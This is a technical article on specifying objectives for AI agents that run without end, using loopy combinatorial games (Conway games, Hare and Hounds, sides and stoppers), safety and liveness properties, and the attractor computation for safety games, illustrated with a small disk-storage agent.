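# Objectives of never losing for AI agents that run without end: what loopy games and safety games show

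## What it means not to lose a game that need not end

An always-on agent is an AI system that keeps working with no final state to reach. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, describes a cycle that repeats indefinitely: an event arrives, and the agent works for a while, saves a record of what happened, and lies idle until the next event. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a product of this kind, Dots, which Shipper (2026) describes in *Vibe Check* as persistent agents inside ChatGPT.

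A customer-support agent is an ordinary example of an agent that has duties but no final request. It must answer requests as they come in, keep track of a complaint across many sessions, and never show one customer's data to another.

The usual methods for building and checking agents assume that the agent's run will end. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, observe that developers mostly build and test language-model agents in episodes, where a task comes in, the agent acts, and everything resets. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, survey ways of verifying what such agents intend to do, and define a plan as a finite sequence of actions whose safety one can judge on a finite record. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the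 Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, points out that this training runs over finite episodes, while a deployed agent often has to act without end.

If a task has an end, the objective can be to reach it. For an agent that runs without end, a natural objective is never to enter a catastrophic state. The agent can fail at this on any day but can never complete it. This raises the questions of whether "never lose" can be an objective when there is nothing to win, and how much of the agent's job it would cover. Two bodies of theory are relevant. Combinatorial game theory, which studies two-player games without chance or hidden information, has a branch for games that may go on forever. The theory of program correctness has dealt since the 1970s with software that should never stop.

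### Positions, plays and strategies

*Conway Games, Algebraically and Coalgebraically* (Honsell and Lenisa, 2011) uses the mathematician John Conway's very sparse notion of a game. Two players, Left and Right, take turns. A position x is a pair of sets, x = (X^L, X^R), where X^L contains the positions Left can move to from x and X^R contains those Right can move to. The player whose turn it is chooses a member of their own set as the new position, and loses if that set is empty. A game consists of its starting position and every position reachable from it.

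Conway concentrated on games that must end. A game is *loopy* if a position can recur, so that play may continue forever. Honsell and Lenisa use *hypergame* for the wider class that includes both kinds. They count endless play as a draw because neither player ever runs out of moves.

A *play* is a sequence of positions that the two players produce by moving alternately. It either ends when a player cannot move or goes on forever. A *strategy* for a player is a rule that picks a move, if there is one, after every finite play that leaves that player to move. The strategy is *winning* if it wins against every strategy the opponent could use. It is *non-losing* if, against every such strategy, it either wins or leads to endless play. In games that must end, the two are the same. Siegel (2009), in *Coping with cycles*, a survey of loopy games, says that a player who gets at least a draw *survives*.

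In chess, a player who is about to be mated can sometimes hold off the loss for as long as the game lasts by checking the enemy king on every move. This is called perpetual check, and it gives the player no prospect of winning. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) covers the general problem of determining which player in a "chess-like" game has a strategy that guarantees at least a draw.

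Honsell and Lenisa prove that a player who has a non-losing strategy also has one that depends only on the current position, not on the history of play, because a loss depends only on who cannot move now. An agent with such a strategy doesn't need to remember how it reached its position, provided that the position contains everything relevant.

### Three very small games

Left and Right are fixed names for two sets of permitted moves. "First player" and "second player" are roles that depend on who starts. A strategy for Left therefore has to work whoever starts, and a strategy for the second player has to work whether that player is Left or Right. Honsell and Lenisa illustrate these distinctions with three games so small that one can solve them by hand:

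a = ({b}, {})  b = ({}, {a})  c = ({c}, {c})

Left can move only from a to b, and Right can move only from b to a. Suppose play starts at a. If Right begins, Right has no move and loses immediately. If Left begins, play alternates between b and a forever, which is a draw. Left therefore has a non-losing strategy but not a winning one. Right has neither, because Right loses when starting. For the same reason, the first player cannot be sure of avoiding a loss. The second player can, since Left wins when moving second and Right draws.

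The game b is the mirror image. Left loses at once if Left starts, and play never ends if Right starts. So Right can avoid losing whoever starts, and so can whichever player moves second.

At position c, each player has exactly one move, which leads back to c. A player loses only when it is their turn and they have no move, which never happens at c. Neither player can lose or win, so Left, Right, the first player and the second player all have non-losing strategies. By contrast, Conway showed that in games that must end, exactly one of the four has a winning strategy.

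| Game | Left starts | Right starts | Who can avoid losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | endless play | Left wins | Left, second player |
| b | Right wins | endless play | Right, second player |
| c | endless play | endless play | Left, Right, first player, second player |

No player in these three games ever has a choice of moves, but a fourth example from Honsell and Lenisa includes one. Let 0 = ({}, {}) be the game with no moves, and let d = ({d′}, {d′}) with d′ = ({d′, 0}, {d′, 0}). Whoever starts at d must move to d′. The second player can then win by moving to 0, where the opponent has no move. The second player could also keep the game going by moving to d′ again, but then the opponent can move to 0 and win. So play from d can go on forever, yet the second player has a winning strategy, and a player who merely prolongs the game can lose it.

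### Three conventions for endless play

The results in the table depend on counting endless play as a draw. Honsell and Lenisa distinguish this *free* convention from two others. In a *fixed* game, every endless play is a win for one named player. In a *mixed* game, some endless plays are draws and others are wins. Siegel gives the example of Hare and Hounds, a board game with a fixed convention in which the hare wins if the hounds never trap it. *Combinatorial Game Theory, Well-Tempered Scoring Games, and a Knot Game* (2011) describes a scheme from *Winning Ways*, a standard treatise on such games, in which endless play is a tie by default, but the rules may name a winner for individual infinite sequences of moves.

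The choice of who wins endless play changes the outcome even in the smallest games. If endless play in a is a win for Left, Left wins a whoever starts. If it is a win for Right, the second player has a winning strategy. In c, the convention alone decides the winner, because the player it names wins without ever making a decision.

For a player who cares only about not losing, though, the free convention, which counts endless play as a draw, is equivalent to the fixed convention that counts it as a win for that player. Under both, the player loses only by running out of moves. A strategy therefore avoids losing in the free game exactly when it wins in the fixed game.

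A *safety game* applies the fixed convention to two players, an agent and its environment. The environment is everything that acts on the agent, including customers, other programs and failing hardware. The specification defines certain *bad states*, and the agent wins exactly when play never enters one. This fits Conway's form if the agent has no move in a bad state and the environment always has a move. The agent can then win only by playing forever.

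Treating the environment as an opponent means requiring a strategy that never loses, whatever the environment does, even though few environments actually work against the agent. The drawback is that the agent may have no such strategy, even where losing is very unlikely.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists reached a similar idea by studying programs. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the terms *safety property*, meaning that something will not happen, and *liveness property*, meaning that something must happen. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls that Robert Floyd had shown how to prove that a program gives the right answer if it stops, and that it does stop. But few programs made of several cooperating processes were supposed to stop, so Lamport needed more general versions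 of both ideas.

His first example was a buffer, a temporary store with room for b messages. One process puts messages in and another takes them out. The first must never add to a full buffer, and the second must never take from an empty one. If n is the number of messages in the buffer, then 0 ≤ n ≤ b must always hold. The proof checks that the program starts in a legitimate state and that every step from a legitimate state leads to another. These two checks cover a run of any length, including an endless one, so they can prove that something never happens. The condition that each step preserves is called an *invariant*.

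*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines the distinction precisely. A run is an infinite sequence of states, and a run that stops counts as repeating its last state forever. A property P is the set of runs that satisfy it.

- P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite beginning σᵢ such that σᵢβ is outside P for every infinite continuation β.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some infinite continuation β such that αβ is in P.

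The first definition means that every violation of a safety property occurs at an identifiable moment and cannot be repaired afterwards. If the support agent sends one customer's address to another, the violation occurs with the first message that contains the address, and no later good conduct puts the run back inside P. A liveness property, such as the requirement that every customer eventually gets an answer, has no such moment. A customer who has waited thirty years has still not established a violation, because the answer could come tomorrow. Only a whole infinite run can violate the property, so nobody can ever observe a violation.

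A monitor that watches only the agent's actions cannot infer that the awaited event will never occur. Someone who knows which algorithm produced the run may well be able to infer this, as Lamport notes in *Liveness*, a session of his online tutorial.

Safety and liveness properties also require different assumptions. In the buffer example, Lamport at first allows runs in which the same process takes every step and the other never gets a turn. The safety proof still holds for these runs, but he has to exclude them before he can prove any liveness property, since a process that never runs never delivers anything. A liveness guarantee therefore depends partly on how the surroundings behave, even where safety does not.

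Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program stops with the right answer" combines "it never stops with a wrong answer" and "it stops". The only property in both classes is the trivial one that every run satisfies. An objective that consists only of bad states to avoid can therefore express the safety part of what people want from an agent, but something else must express any nontrivial liveness part.

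Lamport's tutorial treats infinite runs as a convenient abstraction, like the infinite set of whole numbers, which nobody can write down in full. A duty without a deadline can therefore be meaningful even though no machine runs forever. Lamport also notes that adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, since checking whether something happened within a billion years only requires looking at the first billion years. For example, "every customer eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, but it becomes a safety property if the answer must come within a day, and the bad state is then an unanswered request more than a day old.

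### Goals, duties and prohibitions

Dargasz uses the example of a robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People walk about on the bridge, and sometimes one falls into the water and cannot get out alone. The example illustrates three kinds of demand that one could make of an agent.

Delivering the package is a *terminal goal* because it only has to happen once. In the notation of Lamport's tutorial, it has the form ◇P, which means that P is true at some moment.

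Rescuing whoever falls into the water is a *recurring duty*. One rescue does not end it, because someone else may fall in later. It has the form "P leads to Q", which here means that whenever a person is in the water, that person is out of it then or later. A related form, □◇P, requires P to hold infinitely often, as when a process must keep getting its turn.

Never pushing anyone off the bridge is a *prohibition*. It is a safety property, and the only one of the three demands that already has the form "never enter a bad state".

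A finite record can prove that the robot delivered the package, but not that it never will. The same is true of pushing someone. If people can keep falling into the water, no finite record can prove whether everyone who falls in will be rescued, because anyone in the water may still get out, and someone may later fall in and stay there.

Whether the rescue duty can be stated as a safety property depends on the scenario. In Dargasz's original scenario, a person in the water drowns after a short time, so the duty can be restated as a constraint that nobody drowns. This is a safety property, with a drowning as the obvious bad state. In a variant, people in the water cannot get out but do not drown. The duty to help them remains, but no finite period of neglect violates it, and Dargasz concludes that safety constraints alone cannot enforce it.

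Dargasz has doubts about the restatement even where drowning supplies a deadline, and suggests treating a rescue as a change of task rather than as a limit on how the robot makes its delivery. Writing everything as a prohibition may also leave the robot with no permissible action, if the constraints against pushing and against letting anyone drown both allow no exceptions. For example, a person on the narrow bridge may stand between the robot and someone in the water, so that the robot must either push the one or let the other drown. In game terms, the robot has no non-losing strategy from that position.

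## Hare and Hounds: deciding who gets credit for endless play

Hare and Hounds is an old two-player board game in which one player only has to avoid being caught. Left has three hounds and Right has one hare. On each turn, a player moves one piece along a line to a neighbouring empty point. The hare can go in any direction, while the hounds can go forward or sideways but never back. There are no jumps or captures. The hounds win if the hare has no move on her turn. If that never happens, the hare wins, even though the game has no last move.

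The hare's objective is a safety property, where the bad state is being trapped. The hounds' objective is a liveness property, since they must eventually trap her but have no deadline. Human players need a result, so some versions of the rules give the hare the win once the hounds have moved from side to side ten times in a row. This gives the hounds a deadline, so an onlooker can see the hare win.

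Fox and Geese looks similar but doesn't need a rule for endless play. Left moves four geese on a checkerboard and tries to trap Right's fox. A goose moves one square diagonally forward, and the fox moves one square diagonally in any direction. On an ordinary board each goose can advance at most seven times, so Left runs out of moves after at most 28 turns. Siegel still counts the game as loopy, because Left may be playing a second game alongside it. If Left moves in the second game, the fox can return to an earlier square while the geese stay where they are.

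### An endgame that depends on the convention

The usual Hare and Hounds board has eleven points. The hounds advance from left to right:

```
       b3 --- c3 --- d3
    /  |   \  |   /  |   \
a2 --- b2 --- c2 --- d2 --- e2
    \  |   /  |   \  |   /
       b1 --- c1 --- d1
```

In an endgame from Siegel's survey, the hare is on d1 and the hounds are on c1, c2 and d3. If the hare has to move first, she loses. She has two moves:

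- She goes to d2. The hound on c1 moves to d1, which leaves her only e2. The hound on c2 then moves to d2, and hounds stand on all three points next to her.
- She goes to e2. The hound on c2 moves to d1, and she has to go to d2. The hound on c1 moves to c2, and she has to go back to e2. The hound on c2 then moves to d2. She has lasted six moves instead of four, counting both sides' moves, but the trap is the same.

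If the hounds have to move first, they can't catch her. Their best try is to move a hound from d3 to d2, which forces her to e2. When that hound goes back to d3, she returns to d1, and the starting position recurs with the hounds to move. From e2 she could also go to d2, but that leads into the first of the two traps. Every other move by the hounds either lets her slip past or leads back into the same cycle.

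So whoever moves second wins under the normal rule. If endless play is a draw or a win for the hounds, the result changes, but only when the hounds start:

| Endless play counts as | Hounds start | Hare starts |
|---|---|---|
| a win for the hare | hare wins | hounds win |
| a draw | draw | hounds win |
| a win for the hounds | hounds win | hounds win |

The draw convention would also spoil the game more generally. Even after the hare has slipped past, the hounds can keep moving as long as one of them has a free point beside it, so they could draw a game they have obviously lost.

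### Two fixed games for every free one

In the late 1970s John Conway and his students Clive Bach and Simon Norton showed that one can study a free game γ, where endless play is a draw, through two fixed games, γ⁺ and γ⁻. These are the same as γ except that endless play counts as a win for Left in γ⁺ and for Right in γ⁻.

- To find out whether Left can *win* γ, look at γ⁻. Left can win either game only by making the last move after finitely many turns, so a strategy that wins one wins the other.
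- To find out whether Left can *survive* γ, look at γ⁺, which is equivalent for this purpose.

The middle row of the table above follows from the other two. When the hounds start, they lose if endless play counts against them and win if it counts for them, so the free game is a draw. When the hare starts, the hounds win both fixed versions, so they also win the free one.

A free game has three possible results when Left starts and three when Right starts, which makes nine outcome classes. The two fixed versions lead to the same number. Each has four possible outcomes (Left wins, Right wins, the first player wins or the second player wins), which makes sixteen pairs. Seven of these pairs are impossible because giving Left the credit for endless play can never make Left worse off.

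The table below gives Siegel's names for the nine classes. N stands for the next player to move and P for the previous one. A hat marks a class in which a draw replaces a loss for Left, and an inverted hat marks one in which a draw replaces a win for Left. The examples come from Honsell and Lenisa. They are a, b, c, the game 0 with no moves, and the games 1 = ({0}, {}), −1 = ({}, {0}), \*1 = ({0}, {0}), a₀ = ({b₀}, {0}) and b₀ = ({0}, {a₀}).

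| | Left starts: Left wins | Left starts: draw | Left starts: Right wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right starts: Left wins | L (1) | P̂ (a) | P (0) |
| Right starts: draw | N̂ (b₀) | D (c) | P̌ (b) |
| Right starts: Right wins | N (\*1) | Ň (a₀) | R (−1) |

The free version of the endgame is in the same class as a, but under the normal rule the endgame is in the same class as 0.

### Who can avoid losing, and how much they must remember

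Honsell and Lenisa prove that in every free game, at least one of Left, Right, the first player and the second player has a non-losing strategy. They also describe which combinations can occur, and these match the table. In the corners, one of the four has a winning strategy and none of the others can guarantee a draw. In the middle of each edge, two of the four have non-losing strategies, one from Left and Right and one from the first and second players. In the centre, all four have non-losing strategies.

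A procedure that Aviezri Fraenkel and Yehoshua Perl published in 1975 shows why this works on a finite board. It treats the same arrangement of pieces as two positions, depending on whose turn it is.

1. Mark a position "lost" if the player to move has no move.
2. Mark a position "won" if some move leads to a position marked "lost", and "lost" if every move leads to a position marked "won".
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to mark.

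Every unmarked position is a draw. From an unmarked position, the player to move cannot reach a lost position, or the current one would be marked "won". At least one move must lead to another unmarked position, or the current one would be marked "lost". Each player can therefore keep moving to unmarked positions forever. With an improvement that Siegel credits to Fraenkel, the running time of the marking procedure grows only in proportion to the number of moves in the game's graph of positions.

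The procedure also explains why a non-losing strategy can ignore history. A player in an unmarked position can choose any move to another unmarked position, however the game got there. When the hare is on e2 and the hounds are on c1, c2 and d3, she should go to d1, no matter how many laps have been played.

Winning strategies don't need to depend on history either, but proving this takes a different argument. Honsell and Lenisa construct a memoryless strategy by choosing, for each position, one of the moves that the original strategy makes there. This works for a player who only wants to avoid losing, but it can fail for one who wants to win. For example, a winning strategy might go round a loop twice before it finishes the game. If the memoryless version chooses the move that continues the loop, it will go round forever and never win.

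A player with a winning position can avoid endless play by choosing moves that bring the end closer. The *remoteness* of a position is the number of moves left if the winner hurries and the loser delays. In the endgame, it is six when the hare is to move. On a finite board, a winner who always picks a move that lowers the remoteness is sure to finish, while a player who only has to survive needs no such measure of progress.

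Siegel (2009), in *New results in loopy games*, proves that in a finite game, a single memoryless rule lets Left survive from every position where survival is possible with Left to move. The proof starts with a numbered list of surviving strategies that together cover all these positions. At each position, Left follows the lowest-numbered strategy that could have led there. As play continues, this number can fall but never rise, so it eventually stops changing. From then on, Left follows one surviving strategy, and the finitely many earlier moves don't affect the result.

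These results depend on a simple convention for endless play. Moews (1996), in *Loopy Games and Go*, lets the rules name a winner separately for each infinite sequence of moves. If winners can be assigned arbitrarily, then assuming the axiom of choice, there are games without draws in which neither player has a winning strategy.

### Why the order relation is a greatest fixpoint

Conway ranked games by how good they are for Left. For games that must end, x ≥ 0 means that Left can win x when moving second. His general definition is that x ≥ y holds if

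- there is no Right move from x to a position xᴿ with y ≥ xᴿ, and
- there is no Left move from y to a position yᴸ with yᴸ ≥ x.

The definition refers to itself, but each step replaces a game with one of its options. If all games end, these steps must eventually reach positions with no moves, where both conditions hold automatically.

In a loopy game, the recursive definition of ≥ may never reach an end. In the game c, for example, each player's only move leads back to c. By the definition, c ≥ 0 holds exactly when 0 ≥ c doesn't. So one of the two would have to be true and the other false, even though Left and Right have the same moves in c.

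The trouble comes from the word "no" in the definition. Honsell and Lenisa remove it by defining two relations together, one for the player who moves second and one for the player who moves first. When y is 0, their conditions amount to this:

- Left survives x moving second if, after every Right move, Left survives the new position moving first.
- Left survives x moving first if some Left move leads to a position that Left survives moving second.

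A pair of relations that satisfies both conditions exactly is called a *fixpoint*, and there may be several. The least fixpoint contains only what follows step by step from positions where the game is already over. The greatest contains everything that the conditions do not rule out. For c, the least fixpoint contains no claim that Left survives, because the game is not over at any position of c. The greatest fixpoint does contain that claim, because the only support the conditions require for it is the claim itself.

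That reasoning is circular, but it correctly shows that a player can survive, because nobody runs out of moves in c. Circular reasoning would not prove that a player can win, since a player who can always postpone the win may never win. Honsell and Lenisa therefore use the greatest fixpoint to describe non-losing strategies. In games that must end, the least and greatest fixpoints agree and give Conway's original order.

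The games themselves have a similar definition. Conway built his games up from the empty one, so no game could contain itself. Hernández and Liu (2025) settle on the greatest fixpoint of Conway's construction instead, as Honsell and Lenisa had done, in *Loopy games*, an online discussion about formalising loopy games in the proof language Lean. Two diagrams then represent the same game if they have matching moves at every stage. For example, an endless chain of new positions is the same game as one position with a move back to itself, provided the same players can make the moves.

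### The Swivel Chair Theorem

Conway, Bach and Norton wanted an order that still makes sense when players have several games in front of them and choose one to move in on each turn. In their order, γ ≥ δ means that replacing δ by γ never makes Left worse off, whatever other games are on the table. Let −δ be δ with the roles of Left and Right swapped, and let γ − δ be γ and −δ played side by side. The Swivel Chair Theorem is:

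γ ≥ δ if and only if Left, moving second, can survive both γ⁺ − δ⁺ and γ⁻ − δ⁻.

When play never ends, a player wins the combination by winning every component in which infinitely many moves occur. If the players split these components, the result is a draw. In γ⁺ − δ⁺, endless play counts as a win for Left in γ and for Right in −δ. Left can therefore fail by running out of moves or by letting play go on forever in −δ while only finitely many moves occur in γ. Hwa's tutorial *Loopy Games* (2020) calls the second failure getting *stuck* on −δ. In γ⁻ − δ⁻, endless play counts as a win for Right in γ and for Left in −δ, so Left must not get stuck on γ.

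The name comes from a picture of Left on a swivel chair between two boards. Suppose Left knows how to survive G − H without getting stuck on −H, and H − K without getting stuck on −K. Left has to play G − K against Right, and keeps private copies of −H and H to help.

1. Right moves in G, say. Left looks up the reply in the strategy for G − H.
2. If the reply is in G, Left plays it.
3. If the reply is in −H, Left makes it on the private board, and an assistant copies it to H as if an opponent had moved there.
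4. Left turns to the other board and looks up the reply in the strategy for H − K. If it is in −K, Left plays it. If it is in H, the assistant copies it back to −H, and Left turns round again.

Left cannot keep turning forever while Right waits for a move, because the strategy for G − H would then be stuck on −H, which never happens. So Left always finds a reply in the real game. A similar argument shows that Left does not get stuck on −K. If one only asked whether Left can survive the combination, play could get stuck on a game like c, and the proof would fail at this point.

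### Stoppers and sides

A *stopper* is a game in which alternating play always ends, from any of its positions. Positions in a stopper can still recur if one player makes several moves in a row there while the other plays in another game. All Fox and Geese positions are stoppers. In one of them, the fox can only move back and forth between two squares in a corner, and Left, who plays the geese, can end the game at any turn. If this is the only game being played, Left has to end it on the first turn. If Left has moves in other games, the fox can keep moving back and forth for as long as those moves last.

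Play on a stopper cannot go on forever when the players alternate turns, so comparing two stoppers takes only one test. For stoppers γ and δ, γ ≥ δ if Left can survive γ − δ when moving second. Each stopper also has a unique simplest form.

Hare and Hounds positions are often not stoppers, because the hounds can move sideways. But because endless play counts as a win for the hare, many of them are equal to stoppers, meaning that the position and the stopper are each ≥ the other. The endgame above equals 0, so Left, who plays the hounds, and the hare can each ignore it until the other moves there.

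If γ⁺ equals a stopper s, then s is the *onside* of γ. If γ⁻ equals a stopper t, then t is the *offside*. A game with both is called *stopper-sided* and is written γ = s & t. The onside is the lowest stopper that is ≥ γ, and the offside is the highest stopper that is ≤ γ.

Hwa uses a method called *sidling* to work out the sides of two games that are the same as *a* and *b*. Sidling starts with a bound that is certainly too high and improves it step by step. In the game called **on**, Left can pass forever and Right has no move. No game is better for Left, so *a* and *b* are both at most **on**.

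1. In b, Right's only move is to a. So b is at most the game in which Right can only move to on. That game is worth 0, since whoever starts it loses.
2. In a, Left's only move is to b. So a is at most the game in which Left can only move to 0. That game is 1, a single free move for Left.
3. Going round again changes neither bound.

In the same way, starting from the lowest possible values gives a ≥ 0 and b ≥ −1, so a = 1 & 0 and b = 0 & −1. The credit for endless play in a is therefore worth exactly one move. Left has one spare move if endless play counts as a win for Left, and none if it counts as a win for Right.

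In an example from Moews, the sides are 2 and 1. Left can end the game from the starting position or move to a second position. From there, Left can end the game, or Right can move back to the start. If Left moves first and Right has no spare moves elsewhere, Left wins. If Right has one spare move, the game is a draw, and if Right has two, Left loses. The draw lies between the two sides, where the result depends on who gets credit for endless play.

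### From Smith to Siegel

The first theory of this kind covered *impartial* games, in which both players always have the same moves. In 1966 Cedric Smith extended the classical analysis of Nim, where players take objects from heaps, to impartial games with loops, and Fraenkel did the same independently. Conway's theory of games, published in 1976, included a single chapter on endless play, which drew on Smith's work. Robert Li, a student of Elwyn Berlekamp, then studied loopy games in which moving is always a disadvantage, and found that two ordinary numbers are enough to describe each game. Conway, Bach and Norton replaced the two numbers with two stoppers, and this became the theory of sides.

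They published it in *Winning Ways*, with Fox and Geese as the best-known example, and for about twenty years there was little progress. Moews adapted the theory to Go, where repeated captures can create loops. Then John Tromp and Jonathan Welton found an error in the book's analysis of Fox and Geese. Berlekamp set out to correct it in 2003, and this led to new algorithms and a re-examination of other games, much of it by Siegel. For Hare and Hounds, Berlekamp had already shown in the 1960s that the hare has a winning strategy on large boards, but the hounds win from the usual starting position on the small board above.

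*Cyclic impartial games with carry-on moves* (2025) includes a proof that the player to move can force a draw when two impartial loopy games are played side by side and neither is equivalent to a Nim heap.

### What remains hard

Some games have no sides. Bach found the first, now called Bach's Carousel, in the 1970s by drawing its diagram of positions and moves directly. Siegel reports that similar carousels have since appeared in Hare and Hounds itself, on boards eleven columns long. The marking procedure still determines who wins these positions when they are played alone, but no stopper can stand in for them when they are played alongside other games.

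It is also unknown whether the sum of two finite stoppers always has sides, although Bach found infinite stoppers whose sum doesn't. There is no standard simplest form for loopy games in general, as Burke, Fisher and Tennenhouse (2026) observe in *Mind the Gap*. Hwa lists several mistaken statements in *Winning Ways* and in Siegel's later textbook, which hold for stoppers but not for all loopy games.

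Determining who can avoid losing is much harder when there are infinitely many positions. In *Decidability and Undecidability Results for LIA-Definable Impartial Combinatorial Games*, Feng, Fang and colleagues (2026) study impartial games whose positions are lists of whole numbers. The rules are formulas in linear integer arithmetic, which allows addition, comparison and divisibility by fixed numbers. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such game and position, whether the position is a draw.

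The proof turns a simple computer into a game. The computer has a list of instructions and two counters, which it can raise by one, lower by one or test for zero. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine ever halts. Feng and colleagues encode its state in one whole number,

v = 2ˡ · 3ᵐ · 5ⁿ · 7ⁱ · b,

where l is the number of the current instruction, m and n are the two counters, i is 0 or 1, and b plays no part. If i is 0, the player to move multiplies v by 7. If i is 1, the player to move carries out the instruction and removes the factor 7. For example, an instruction to raise the first counter multiplies v by 3 and changes the power of 2 to that of the next instruction. The game ends when the machine has reached a halting instruction and i is 1.

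Neither player ever has a choice, so play goes on forever exactly when the machine never halts. A position with i = 0 is then either a win for the player to move or a draw, and an algorithm that could always decide which would also solve the halting problem. The marking procedure still finds every draw in Hare and Hounds on any finite board.

The difficulty remains even without loops. Feng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general which player wins, even if every play must end and draws are therefore impossible. In their construction, the first player begins by choosing how many steps of the machine to run. This number can be as large as the player likes, so every play is finite but there is no bound on how long a play can last.

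## A storage agent: solving a safety game step by step

The marking procedure that settles Hare and Hounds is closely related to one that engineers use to produce controllers for machines that must never fail. A small storage agent shows how the engineering version works. The agent looks after a disk that holds up to 3 units of data and starts empty. In each round the environment adds 0, 1 or 2 units, and then the agent archives up to 2 units, which removes them from the disk. A level above 3 is a bad state, because the disk has overflowed.

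A state consists of the level and whose turn it is. Each state is labeled E on the environment's turn or A on the agent's, followed by the level. Play starts at E0. From there the environment can move to A0, A1 or A2. From A2 the agent can move to E2, E1 or E0 by archiving 0, 1 or 2 units. There are ten states, E0 to E3 and A0 to A5, and the bad ones are A4 and A5.

### From Church's problem to safety games

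In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed a problem now also known as reactive synthesis. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) describes the task as constructing a program that meets a given specification, or determining that none exists. The program receives an endless stream of inputs and has to answer each one before the next arrives. The storage agent likewise has to decide how much to archive before it knows how much data will come next.

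Robert McNaughton first observed that the problem can be restated as a game, according to *The Church Synthesis Problem with Parameters* (2007). One player chooses the inputs and the other the outputs. The second player wins if the infinite sequence of inputs and outputs satisfies the specification, so a correct program is a winning strategy for that player. In 1969 Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved the problem for specifications in a logic that can refer to moments in time and to sets of moments. They proved that one of the two players always has a winning strategy, that a finite-state machine can carry it out, and that an algorithm can construct the machine.

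After that result, researchers mostly studied finite-state systems, although Church's original question was wider, as *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) points out. The storage agent is a finite-state system because its disk has only a few possible levels.

Control engineers developed a related theory called supervisory control, in which a high-level controller may disable some of the actions of the controllers below it. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published their work on it in 1987. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues in *Communications of the ACM*, places today's shields for learning agents within this framework.

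Büchi and Landweber's theorem covers liveness properties as well as safety properties, and its proof requires advanced techniques. Safety games are much easier to solve. In *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games*, Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer (2014) describe a safety game as one in which players move a token on a finite graph. Each state belongs to the player who moves the token from it.

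### The attractor

The agent has to know which states are already hopeless, because refusing moves that lead straight into a bad state isn't enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet.

These states form the attractor, which one can compute backwards from the set Bad of bad states:

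Attr₀ = Bad

Attrᵢ₊₁ consists of all states in Attrᵢ, every environment state with at least one move into Attrᵢ, and every agent state whose moves all lead into Attrᵢ.

Each step adds to the losing set every state where the environment has at least one move into the set, and every state where all of the agent's moves lead into it. The set never shrinks and the graph is finite, so eventually a step adds nothing. The set at that point is the attractor, and the remaining states are the safe region.

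To see that this is correct, take a state that entered the attractor at step i. If it is the environment's turn, the environment can move to a state that entered earlier. If it is the agent's turn, every move leads to such a state. So the environment can make the step number fall with each move and force play into a bad state within i moves. Now take a state outside the attractor. If it is the environment's turn, no move leads into the attractor, or the procedure would have added the state. If it is the agent's turn, at least one move stays outside, for the same reason. So the agent can keep play outside the attractor forever and avoid every bad state, since they are all inside it.

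The attractor is the smallest set that contains the bad states and to which the rule adds nothing. It is a least fixpoint, because each state is in it only because of a finite chain that ends in a bad state. The safe region is the matching greatest fixpoint. Bloem, Egly and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications*, describe the textbook algorithm in this second form. It starts with all the states that are not bad and repeatedly removes those from which the agent cannot guarantee staying in the set. Honsell and Lenisa needed the same kind of definition for non-losing strategies.

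The running time is linear in the size of the graph, meaning the number of states plus the number of moves. A program can achieve this by keeping a counter at each agent state of the moves that do not yet lead into the attractor. When a state joins the attractor, for each move into it from an agent state, the program lowers that agent state's counter by one. An agent state joins when its counter reaches zero. The program therefore handles each move only once.

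### Solving the storage game

The calculation for the disk takes one step:

1. Attr₀ contains A4 and A5.
2. From E2 the environment can add 2 units and reach A4. From E3 it can add 1 or 2 units and reach A4 or A5. So E2 and E3 join the attractor. From E0 and E1 the level cannot rise above 3 in one move.
3. From each of A0, A1, A2 and A3 the agent can reach E0 or E1, so nothing else joins.

Apart from the overflows themselves, only E2 and E3 are lost. The table shows where each of the agent's moves leads.

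| State | Archive 0 | Archive 1 | Archive 2 | Safe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | E0 | – | – | 0 |
| A1 | E1 | E0 | – | 0 or 1 |
| A2 | E2, lost | E1 | E0 | 1 or 2 |
| A3 | E3, lost | E2, lost | E1 | 2 |

At A3 the agent must archive 2 units, and at A2 at least 1. At A0 and A1 it may make any available move. In other words, it must leave at most 1 unit on the disk at the end of a turn.

At E2, the disk is still one third empty and nothing has gone wrong, but the agent no longer controls the result. The environment adds data before the agent's next turn, and the agent avoids losing only if the amount is small. The agent made its mistake one move earlier, at A2 or A3.

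### When the agent archives too slowly

Suppose that the agent can archive only 1 unit per turn. Everything else stays the same, but the attractor now spreads over the whole graph:

| Step | New states | Why they are lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A4, A5 | the disk has overflowed |
| 1 | E2, E3 | the environment can add 2 units and cause an overflow |
| 2 | A3 | the agent can only move to E3 or E2 |
| 3 | E1 | the environment can add 2 units and reach A3 |
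| 4 | A2 | the agent can only move to E2 or E1 |
| 5 | E0 | the environment can add 2 units and reach A2 |
| 6 | A0, A1 | the agent can only move to E0 or E1 |

The environment wins from an empty disk by adding 2 units every time. If the agent archives as much as it can, the level goes from 0 up to 2, down to 1, up to 3, down to 2 and up to 4. The disk overflows on the environment's third move. This is the fifth move overall, which matches the step number of E0. If the agent archives less, the overflow comes sooner.

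A larger disk only delays the overflow. Each round can add 1 unit more than the agent removes, so with a capacity of 1,000 the disk can overflow on the environment's thousandth move. The agent's guarantee then has a horizon of 999 rounds, which may be enough for a machine that gets regular maintenance. No increase in capacity makes the horizon infinite, but an archiving rate of 2 does, even with the small disk.

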